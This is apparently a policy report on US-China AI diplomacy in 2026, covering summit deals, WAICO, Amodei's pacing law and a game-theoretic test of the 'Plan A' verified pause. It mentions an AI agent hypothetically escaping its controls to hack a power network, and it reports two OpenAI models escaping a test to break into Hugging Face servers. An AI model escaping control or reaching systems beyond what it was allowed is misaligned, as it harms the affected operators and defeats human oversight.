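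An incident channel can still be useful. Suppose an AI agent built by an American company escapes its controls and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Without a warning, Chinese officials might take it for an American attack and retaliate. A call from Washington could prevent that if Beijing believed it. Both countries gain from such a channel whichever is ahead, and neither has to slow down, but the channel doesn't make such an escape less likely.

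The day after the talks ended, Trump told reporters why he had not gone further: "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." He added that a country in the lead does not open up its technology (Al Jazeera, republished by ChinaTechNews as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He also said that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI, that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that fears of catastrophe resembled what he called the hoaxes about climate change and Russia. He said people who wanted to slow AI were trying to stop American progress.

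Trump's word "integrate" suggests that he was thinking of shared research or technology, which would help the follower more than the leader. Under a mutual limit, by contrast, each country could keep its models and methods secret while inspectors checked its data centres. Trump's remark about brakes was about slowing down in general, so it covers a mutual limit too, but he did not say how he would respond if China agreed to the same limit.

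A week later Trump again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)).

### The Shenzhen meeting

The government's tone was warmer by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had prepared the incident channel, said in a speech on 10 November that the next round of talks should help prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Such an exchange goes further than a hotline, because a country that learns a better test can avoid releasing a dangerous system. It would also require each side to reveal some of what its models can do,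 which *Racing to the Precipice* suggests could make a close race more dangerous.

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware. Bessent later said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. He added that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while trying to build their own, and that he thought China was probably many years behind.

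Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what the minimum would be. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).

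Bessent reported the most specific result the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He said competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement, but American laboratories still needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

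The new understanding covers far more than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is also much vaguer. Bessent did not define a major action, and an officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's recommendation is "involved" in some sense. Inspectors would struggle to check compliance, because the difference between an autonomous system and a supervised one may be a software setting. The promise also requires little sacrifice, since commanders have their own reasons to want control over major operations.

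Bessent expected Trump and Xi to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Meanwhile, the argument over domestic rules had become more concrete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law for frontier AI companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and allow the government to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

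David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios report *AI leaders beg* (2026). Economists use this term when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests, often because large companies support rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. If compliance costs $50 million a year, for example, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. Vance had made a similar point in Paris when he said that restrictions would favour incumbents.

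The charge is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Assessments and testing are largely fixed costs, so they favour big companies, although a law that applied only to frontier developers would exempt most start-ups. The waiting period would mainly burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, but it could still suit them if it stopped their closest American rivals from overtaking them in the meantime. Even if the rules benefited Anthropic, they could still make AI safer.

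The harder problem for Amodei's plan is China. If each wait of 60 to 90 days delayed American companies by its full length, and Chinese companies did not wait, the seven-month lead that Finke assumes would shrink to four or five months after the first wait and to between one and three after the second. A third could eliminate it. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because they would then have to wait too, or if American companies used the time for other useful work. But a government that cares most about its lead would want either a similar rule in China or tighter limits on Chinese chips before it accepted repeated delays. So far, the American government has tightened the limits.

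### Which motives fit the record

US officials have given several reasons for resisting international rules on AI, and most of their speeches mix these reasons together. What the government accepted and refused is better evidence of which reasons matter.

Table 10. International AI proposals and the US response

| | Other participants | Limit on AI development | US response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 60 countries, including China | None | Declined |
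| UN role in governing AI, September 2025 | All UN members | None specified | Rejected |
| Declaration on AI Opportunity, June 2026 | More than 20 countries | None | Launched it |
| Incident channel and dialogue, September 2026 | China | None | Agreed |
| Human involvement in major military actions, November 2026 | China | None | Agreed |
| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | China | Undefined | Agreed in principle |

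Dislike of international bodies explains this pattern better than the burden of a limit, because none of the proposals contained a limit. The government refused to join a broad multilateral statement and rejected a role for the UN, but it made agreements directly with its main rival and led a group of its own. It did not object to every kind of rule, since it was considering reviews of frontier models at home while it opposed international oversight.

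Distrust of China is plain in Vance's warning about authoritarian suppliers and in the chip restrictions, but it does not seem to be the main obstacle to agreements. If it were, the United States should have found it easier to sign a statement with 60 countries than to make deals with China alone. Distrust would also lead a government to demand strong verification. Trump's explanation in September was that America was ahead, not that China would cheat. Distrust might matter much more if the two countries negotiated a real limit, because either could then cheat on it.

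Officials often mention military advantage. Kratsios told the Security Council that AI would help soldiers and leaders decide faster and understand events better, and Bessent linked the American lead to defence against cyberattacks. Yet the Paris statement did not cover military AI, and the most specific promise of the period concerns military operations. The desire for military advantage therefore explains the chip controls well but the refusal in Paris poorly. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together.

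Companies do not dictate American AI policy. Vance defended American technology companies against European regulators in 2025, but Trump refused in 2026 when the heads of several leading AI companies asked for a slower pace. The chip restrictions also cost Nvidia potential sales. Still, companies disagree among themselves, and a president can choose which of them to listen to. Trump's preference for a voluntary accord over legislation suits any company that would rather not have binding rules.

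Economic and technological leadership is the motive with the most support. Vance, Kratsios, Bessent and Trump all named it as an aim, and Trump gave it as his reason for not cooperating with China. Reuters also reported, in The Straits Times, that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is a concern for relative gains, because Trump argued that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead, not that a joint limit would make Americans poorer.

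A lead changes what a state should want. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a model with payoffs of *V* for winning, −*V* for losing, −*D* for a catastrophe and 0 for a halt. If the leader would win 88% of races and the winner has a 15% risk of causing the catastrophe, racing is worth 0.85 × (0.88 − 0.12) × *V* − 0.15 × *D* to the leader. The leader therefore prefers a halt only if the catastrophe is at least 4.3 times as bad as winning is good. At parity the first term is zero, and both states prefer a halt however small *D* is. The follower always prefers a halt, so its support for limits may not reflect concern for safety.

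The leader's answer also depends on how likely it thinks the catastrophe is. If it puts the risk at 1% instead of 15%, a halt makes sense only if the catastrophe would be about 75 times as bad as winning would be good. Trump compared the danger to a hoax, and Kratsios called it an ideological fixation. A leader with those beliefs would refuse a halt even if it trusted its rival completely and verification were perfect. Bessent's interest in testing models before release suggests that others in the government take the risk more seriously.

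In this model, a halt would become more attractive to Washington if China caught up. The chip restrictions are meant to prevent that, so to the extent that they work, they also make the United States less willing to accept a mutual limit.

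## China's proposals for global AI rules and the countries asked to choose sides

China proposed global governance of AI while American officials were rejecting it. Between 2023 and 2026 the Chinese government launched a governance initiative, a plan to train people in poorer countries, an action plan and an international organisation, none of which would require AI developers in China or elsewhere to slow down.

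### What the texts would bind

Premier Li Qiang presented the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Its 13 points list things countries should do, such as building digital infrastructure, agreeing on technical standards, assessing risks and helping developing countries catch up. The plan has no threshold for dangerous systems and no inspectors, so a government could endorse all of it without changing its laws.

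Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and the proposal became a treaty a year later. The treaty is binding, but the duties that law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) describes in an article-by-article analysis concern the organisation itself. Members must pay annual contributions, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and give at least a year's notice before leaving. The organisation is to match suppliers of AI with users, align technical standards, encourage open-source development and help members address risks. It covers only civilian AI.

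The organisation's members decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those voting. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes could then pass a decision. In theory, China could therefore lose a vote on a safety rule. Magliveras thinks the organisation might one day issue binding principles. But a member that disliked them could leave after a year.

Chinese state media present the lack of limits as a reason to join. In *World AI Cooperation Organization to Focus on Three Areas of Work*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Sun and Zhou (2026) write that joining the organization will not bring "unnecessary" restrictions on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. On 6 November, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026) approved China's ratification of the organization's founding treaty. China was the first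 country to ratify, according to Yicai's *China First to Ratify the Agreement Establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and the treaty needs three ratifications to enter into force.

At the UN, Chinese officials have mostly talked about participation and access. In May 2026, a vice minister promoted China's role in shaping UN-led frameworks. In July, Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said China was helping countries share the benefits of AI.

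Support for the UN and for shared access puts little burden on Chinese developers. A UN forum gives every country a voice, and sharing technology wins users for Chinese models. Limits on development would burden developers more. The clearest recent statement of the official position is Qing Yuan's (2026) essay *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, published in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing wants states to respect each other's right to choose their own form of regulation, and opposes imposing a single template. Qing also wants industry to have reasonable room to experiment, within safety "red lines" that the essay does not define.

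China requires its own developers to register their models and pass a review before offering a service to the public, and it restricts what the models may be trained on and what they may produce. So Beijing's resistance, like Washington's, is to limits written by others.

### Would a slower America suit China?

American critics suspect that China wants rules because it is behind in AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, give two reasons why Beijing would favour AI arms control. First, they expect China to cheat, because the Communist Party can ignore treaties, while American courts enforce them. Second, China trails in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would benefit from "slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up".

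The second argument is sound in theory. In the zero-sum model applied to the United States above, the follower always prefers a halt. The follower could even propose a limit that affected only the leader. If the largest American training run used ten times as much compute as the largest Chinese one, a cap just above the Chinese level would at first restrict only American developers.

But China has proposed no such cap. Its 2025 plan caps nothing, although Dodge and Hochberg think both governments' 2025 plans treat AI as something to count and cap like missiles. WAICO has no authority over a country that stays out, although they also suggest it could impose "regulatory delay on the leader".

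The September debate about a slowdown is a better test of whether China cares about its gap with the United States. Dario Amodei called for slower development, but he wanted to limit any slowdown so that the United States kept its lead, and to maintain the restrictions on chip sales to China. China's Foreign Ministry responded by criticising fearmongering and "vicious competition", whereas a government that simply wanted American companies to slow down should have been pleased. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University objecting to governance that would "lock in existing technological advantages". One would expect a follower that cares about the gap to object, because it gains nothing from a slowdown that preserves the gap.

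So far, China has asked for fewer restrictions on itself rather than more on the United States, the current leader. Qing condemns repeated rounds of unilateral export controls, and ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China accuses the United States of trying to build a monopoly. China may expect to catch up without a halt, or it may not want foreign inspectors in its data centres, but its public statements don't show which.

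The charge of cheating is harder to judge, since no agreement limiting AI exists for China to break. Dodge and Hochberg rely on China's record in trade agreements and on comparisons with Soviet arms control and with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles. These are reasons to demand inspections, but they consider inspections almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. That objection applies to rules on how people use AI and is weaker against a limit on training, where inspectors would look for large numbers of chips.

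### Fear of losing control

In an essay published on 16 November, Qing also warns in unusually stark terms that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing writes that during an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop unintended goals and might even threaten human survival.

*Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called a journal essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers take the key term more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

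The essay is one of several Chinese texts that treat loss of control as a risk. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan's *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Escapes Control?* (2026), a commentary published on *Qiushi*'s website, treated the incident as evidence that the danger is real. In September, China published the third version of its AI safety framework, which lists loss of control among the risks. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at Anthropic describe.

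This concern is probably sincere. Chinese diplomats have a reason to sound responsible at the UN, but the concern also appears in *Qiushi*, which is written in Chinese and read by Party officials. The government plans to speed up AI legislation at home too, which is unlikely to be aimed at a foreign audience.

The proposed remedies are much milder than the warning. Zhong writes that AI should be governed faster while development continues, and that refusing to develop or use it is never the answer. Qing suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust. Cooperation on flood forecasts, for example, would not directly help control a frontier model.

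Like any state in a trust dilemma, China could fear a catastrophe and still refuse to slow down alone, so its failure to propose a pause does not prove that the fear is insincere. But without such a proposal, nobody knows how much income or influence Beijing would give up to reduce the risk. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security forum in Beijing that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI, but he also asked how China and the United States could manage the balance.

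### Customers and standards

The hope of gaining influence in developing countries explains more of what China has proposed. Xi Jinping described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. WAICO's first priority is to help members build their own AI capacity, and China has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years.

The founding members fit this aim. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania (CCTV News' *More Countries Sign the Agreement Establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). By November, 38 countries had signed.

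Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (War on the Rocks) that a country that sets standards helps its own companies export and raises its rivals' costs. Chinese standards include political requirements. For example, one benchmark from a government think tank tests models on "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty.

Suppose a small country adopted a similar test, and passing it cost an American company $10 million but a Chinese company almost nothing, because its models had already passed at home. If the market was worth $8 million to either company, only the Chinese one would enter. China would gain a customer without slowing American research.

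Wong and Fedasiuk's argument is about markets, although they are often grouped with the critics who think China wants to hold America back. They also accept that China's engagement may be more show than substance, and they want the United States to take part in multilateral bodies instead of leaving them to Beijing. That recommendation makes sense only if such bodies can be useful to any country that takes part.

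### The build-up at home

China is planning for its AI industry to keep growing. In 2017 the government set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the country's core AI industries by 2030. They were already worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The state also set up a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI investment in early 2025.

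China could pursue the adoption targets of its "AI Plus" plan during a pause, but its companies are also racing to build better models. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026) describes three major Chinese releases in summer 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 appeared in July, the month of Xi's speech on AI governance, and came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking. DeepSeek's V4 Pro followed in August. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came first on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, ahead of models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

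All three companies released their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so anyone can download and run the models. This helps poorer countries, because Chinese models cost a fraction of what comparable American ones do. But weights are hard to withdraw once released. Qing warns that criminals use open-source tools to mass-produce fake content and that AI-driven attacks hit water and power systems in several cities in 2026. WAICO's treaty still encourages open-source development, and on this point the Chinese government has given access priority over control.

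### Countries without a frontier laboratory

Most countries have no company that could build a frontier model. They are exposed to accidents and attacks involving other countries' AI but have little power over its developers, so they have good reason to want international rules. A limit on training would also cost them little income today.

The countries asked to choose sides object to rules that would stop them from ever catching up in AI. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed nuclear weapons only to the five countries that had tested one before 1967. Most others joined, partly because the treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. India called the treaty discriminatory, stayed out and tested a device in 1974. An AI treaty that licensed only existing laboratories would prompt the same complaint.

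Countries with a better chance of building a frontier AI industry would be more likely to refuse a treaty that ruled one out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a treaty would reduce each country's expected losses from AI accidents by 1 but prevent it from ever having a frontier industry worth 30. A country with a 2% chance of building that industry would give up an expected 0.6 and should join. A country with a 10% chance would give up 3 and should refuse, unless the treaty also gave it something worth at least 2, such as cheap access to the best models. Ambitious countries such as India and Brazil would therefore demand more than Laos or Togo.

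The current distribution of AI strengthens these concerns. According to World Bank figures cited by Qing, a few developed countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of venture capital investment in the sector. For *If AI Has a 20% Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?*, Zhang (2026) interviewed Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, who described African countries that are still building power grids and internet connections but already feel forced into the AI race and fear becoming dependent on foreign technology. He wants the race to slow down so that they have time to prepare. But he said other countries would have little reason to slow down on their own if either the United States or China refused to be bound.

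### New Delhi and Geneva

India hosted the next global AI summit after Paris, in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its closing declaration, including China and, unlike in Paris, the United States. The declaration supports wider access to AI and calls for secure and trustworthy systems, but it relies on voluntary initiatives. At the same summit Kratsios "totally" rejected global governance, so Washington seems to object more to international bodies with authority than to joint statements.

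In July, governments met in Geneva for the first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The forum is for exchanging views, so it created no new obligations, and attending did not mean endorsing UN oversight. Magliveras sees no prospect that these UN initiatives will produce binding law and notes that no AI treaty is under discussion there.

António Guterres was more enthusiastic. He attended the WAICO ceremony in Shanghai, called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, and said that every nation needs "a seat at the table". Any state can join the organisation, which appeals to governments that had no part in writing the rules for earlier technologies.

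### The draft letter

In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft US State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the American-led statement on AI opportunity. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), a Global Times article hostile to the American position, quotes Reuters's account at length. According to the draft, the signatories' commitment "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft does not name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways", and that those joining China's framework would be excluded from the US-led coalition. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether it would change before then.

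Table 11. The two groups that countries may have to choose between

| | US-led coalition | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 35 (August 2026) | 38 (November 2026) |
| Legal form | Non-binding | Treaty, not yet in force in early November |
| Main attraction | A place in the supply chain for American AI and advanced chips | Training, technical cooperation and open-source AI |
| Limit on frontier AI | None | None |
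| Membership of the other group | Excluded, under the draft letter | Allowed |

The threat would be strongest against countries that want to build large data centres. The United States and its partners control most of the supply of advanced chips and can withhold them, whereas anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model without joining WAICO. A country planning data centres might therefore give up WAICO membership and lose only some training and a vote. The threat means little to Cuba or Iran, which have no prospect of joining the American coalition. The choice is most awkward for Southeast Asia, where most states signed the WAICO agreement, according to Magliveras, but many also depend on trade with the United States.

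Neither group limits AI development, so the letter asks countries to choose whose suppliers and standards to use, not whether to put safety ahead of speed. Having to choose could still make it harder to agree on a limit later. A cap on training would need the cooperation of countries that host large data centres, because companies could otherwise move their work there. If those countries could belong to only one of the two groups, the main place left to negotiate with all of them would be the UN, whose authority over AI the United States rejects.

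## Plan A: could a verified US–China pause hold?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed a pause, but in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American research group known for its forecasts of rapid AI progress, published a detailed plan for one. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that under Plan A the two countries would agree to a "verified slowdown". According to the group's *AI 2040*, the plan is a recommendation, not a prediction, and would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

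In November, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tested whether such an agreement could last in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In an example built mostly on assumed numbers, Gan finds that a pause stops being worthwhile after about a year and a half, whereas Plan A's pause lasts five years.

### The terms

Under Plan A, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains how the two countries would check on each other. They would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then trace existing chips through sales records and power use. By the plan's estimate, this would find 98.5% of existing chips. Finally, they would move the chips to licensed data centres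 that the other side's auditors could inspect.

Companies would have to publish how they train their models, but the weights would stay secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that this openness would let other companies and countries catch up, which he considers an advantage.

The plan would cost little income, because expert-level AI would stay in use during the pause and the two governments would allow the economy to grow by up to one doubling a year. The United States would mainly give up its lead. Its compute advantage over China would shrink from tenfold before the deal to less than twofold by 2040, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. In September, Trump ruled out giving up that lead. Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%.

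### Catching a leader that has stopped

In Gan's model, the follower advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader, copying its published methods and studying its products. This learning closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

A simplified version with a constant research speed shows the effect. Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower is six months behind. It initially gains about 17 units a month, 13.3 from learning and 3.4 from its own research. Once the gap has shrunk to 50, it gains only 6.6 a month from learning. Just before it draws level, it has almost nothing left to copy and gains about 3.4 a month. The follower therefore takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, rather than the six it would take at its initial pace.

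The leading country could use those 12 months to pause alone. In Gan's simulations, that lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27%. The case for an agreement therefore depends on longer pauses, which the leader cannot manage alone without being overtaken. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7%. All these figures assume that the first country to reach expert-level AI can end the danger from the other's programme. If it cannot, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79%.

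### The price of deterrence

Gan values survival at 1 for each country and control of the most advanced AI at another 4, which the two share equally unless one advances while the other pauses. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

A joint pause is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8, or 1. A country that advances secretly and meets no response gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2, while the country that keeps waiting gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but unlike in the one-move race models, the betrayed country can respond. If it discovers the breach in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up with 1.

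A country deciding whether to cheat therefore compares a certain payoff of 2.5 with a gamble that yields 3.2 if it goes undetected and 1 if it is caught. It does better to comply if the chance of discovery within the response window is at least 32%. With a 12-month window, monitoring meets that threshold even if it takes 31 months on average to uncover a secret programme. In Gan's example, monitoring at this level lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, which is less than the 1.5 each gains by pausing instead of racing.

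A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating not worth the risk, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring, a breach at the start of the pause would succeed 51% of the time. Those odds would do little to reassure senators who wanted proof that China could not break out.

### Why the window shrinks

Chip factories keep working during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with its square root, so capacity doubles every year. After two years, a secret programme could do research four times as fast as at the start of the pause. The leader would be no further ahead, because its best model would not have changed. Monitoring would then need to have the same 32% chance of discovering the programme in less time, which costs more.

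Table 12. Monitoring during a pause that is worth 1.5 more than racing

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring to each country | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower needs only 6.9 months to catch up. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

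### Nineteen months against five years

Table 13. How long both countries gain from a monitored pause

| Change to the example | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
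| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the joint pause safer and so more valuable. Gan's simulations suggest that this research would cut the risk during a 36-month pause by 32%, and the table applies that cut to the example's 10% risk.

Gan models a 36-month pause in which a secret programme started after month 31.8 could not catch up before the scheduled restart, so month 31.8 is not a breaking point. In a longer pause with monitoring at half the cost, the same equations suggest the pause could hold for about three years. For it to hold for all five years of Plan A, monitoring would have to cost roughly a sixth of what Gan assumes.

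Plan A's figures for compute are more favourable to a pause. Gan's compute quadruples every year, whereas Plan A's grows by a factor of between 1.3 and 2 a year from 2034. Gan's equations give a limit of about month 50 in the middle of that range and about month 34 at the top. On that basis, a five-year pause is slightly out of reach.

Other features of Plan A make it harder to keep. Gan's pause begins when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research, but Plan A's begins later, when AI reaches the level of top experts. In the default forecast in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, superintelligence would follow only two months later without an agreement. If a breach becomes decisive when it reaches superintelligence, the response window could already be as short as two months when the pause begins. The pause could then begin only if monitoring cost less than 30% of Gan's figure.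 Plan A's openness also brings the two countries closer to equality, which shortens the window in most of Gan's variations.

Nearly all the model's inputs are assumptions. The six-month gap and the 12 months needed to catch up come from the AI Futures Project, so the model is not an independent check on them. Gan chose the risks in the game, the cost of monitoring, and the values of survival and control, and says there is no evidence to guide the choice of the last two. The leader's 12-month window for cheating is also an assumption. The model treats a country as beaten once its rival overtakes it, yet in Gan's simulation, a leader that kept to the pause for the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach expert-level AI first. The result that depends least on these choices is that a pause gets more expensive to police as long as compute grows.

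In most of the race models, a large enough danger of catastrophe makes a pause stable, but in Gan's simulations a very high risk can prevent a pause from holding. If a race would carry an 80% risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than restart. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research gradually lowers the risk, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. With monitoring at its original cost, cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4.

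### What inspectors would learn

Gan's model counts only the resources spent on monitoring. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a state's security. A full register of data centres would show that a country was keeping its word, but would also give a rival's air force a list of targets. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes a similar objection to Plan A: each side would still have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying, although the plan's supporters describe its verification as trustless.

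Exposure can be added to Table 12 as a further loss. At the start, each country's gain is 0.64 after monitoring is deducted, so it would refuse if it thought it would lose more than that from exposure. By month 18, an expected loss of 0.05 would be enough to make it refuse.

Cost may not be the main obstacle to verifying a pause. Rodriguez and Cox report that the AI Futures Project expects the first verification hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre. Delaying AI's gains by a year would cost the United States about $170 billion, even on Acemoglu's low forecast. If the hardware estimate is right, a government that accepted a pause would be unlikely to refuse to pay for verification.

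Better technology could reduce the exposure. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), verifying rules for AI in data centres appears possible within a few years, given a serious effort. One scheme would install single-purpose devices in data centres and add a jointly verified facility for privacy-preserving computations. Inspectors could then learn, without seeing the model, whether a training run broke the rules. The work is at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says inspectors could begin counting chips by hand immediately, but they would need to enter the buildings. The think tank IFP wants Washington to prepare verification measures through its AI dialogue with China, which the two governments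 announced along with the 2026 incident channel.

Inspectors cannot check undiscovered data centres, but Plan A calculates that the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. However, *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

### Can the leader promise not to use its lead?

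A pause postpones the question of what the first country to build superintelligence will do with it. If Beijing expected a United States with superintelligence to threaten China's survival, it would have a strong reason to cheat on the pause or even to attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival.

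A government could not prove its good intentions by spending money, because an aggressive government would spend it too, having even more to gain from avoiding an attack while it builds its advantage. Public promises work only if a government would lose more by breaking them than it would gain from domination. A new president may also have different intentions. Patell and Guest see more promise in assets that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word, though states have little experience of such arrangements. Developers could also build AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, but nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and a rival would struggle to verify that it does.

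Patell and Guest think that several such measures together might be enough if the rival is unsure whether AI will bring dominance. That uncertainty fits the current situation better than the worst case does, since James Fearon and others doubt that AI would allow a disarming strike on a nuclear power.

In Gan's model, a leader can make a pause last longer by reassuring its rival, but it can also reassure its rival too much. If both countries came to value survival without control at 1.5 instead of 1, and control at 3.5 instead of 4, cheating would be less tempting. The pause would last until about month 30, almost as long as if monitoring cost half as much. But if survival without control were worth 2 and control 3, a country that discovered cheating would get 1.4 by waiting and 1.3 by restarting. It would therefore wait, and the follower could cheat without fear of a response.

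### Leaving the agreement

Plan A would let the pause continue past 2040 if researchers had not yet learned to make superintelligence safe. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no decision procedures. Finke offers one for a limit on training compute. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end.

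If a pause has a fixed end, developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend its last years preparing to race, but the fixed end also protects the leader. In Gan's model, a first pause of less than 12 months would end before a cheating follower could catch up, even if nobody noticed the breach. An extension agreed two years later would have to be shorter than six months to give the same protection.

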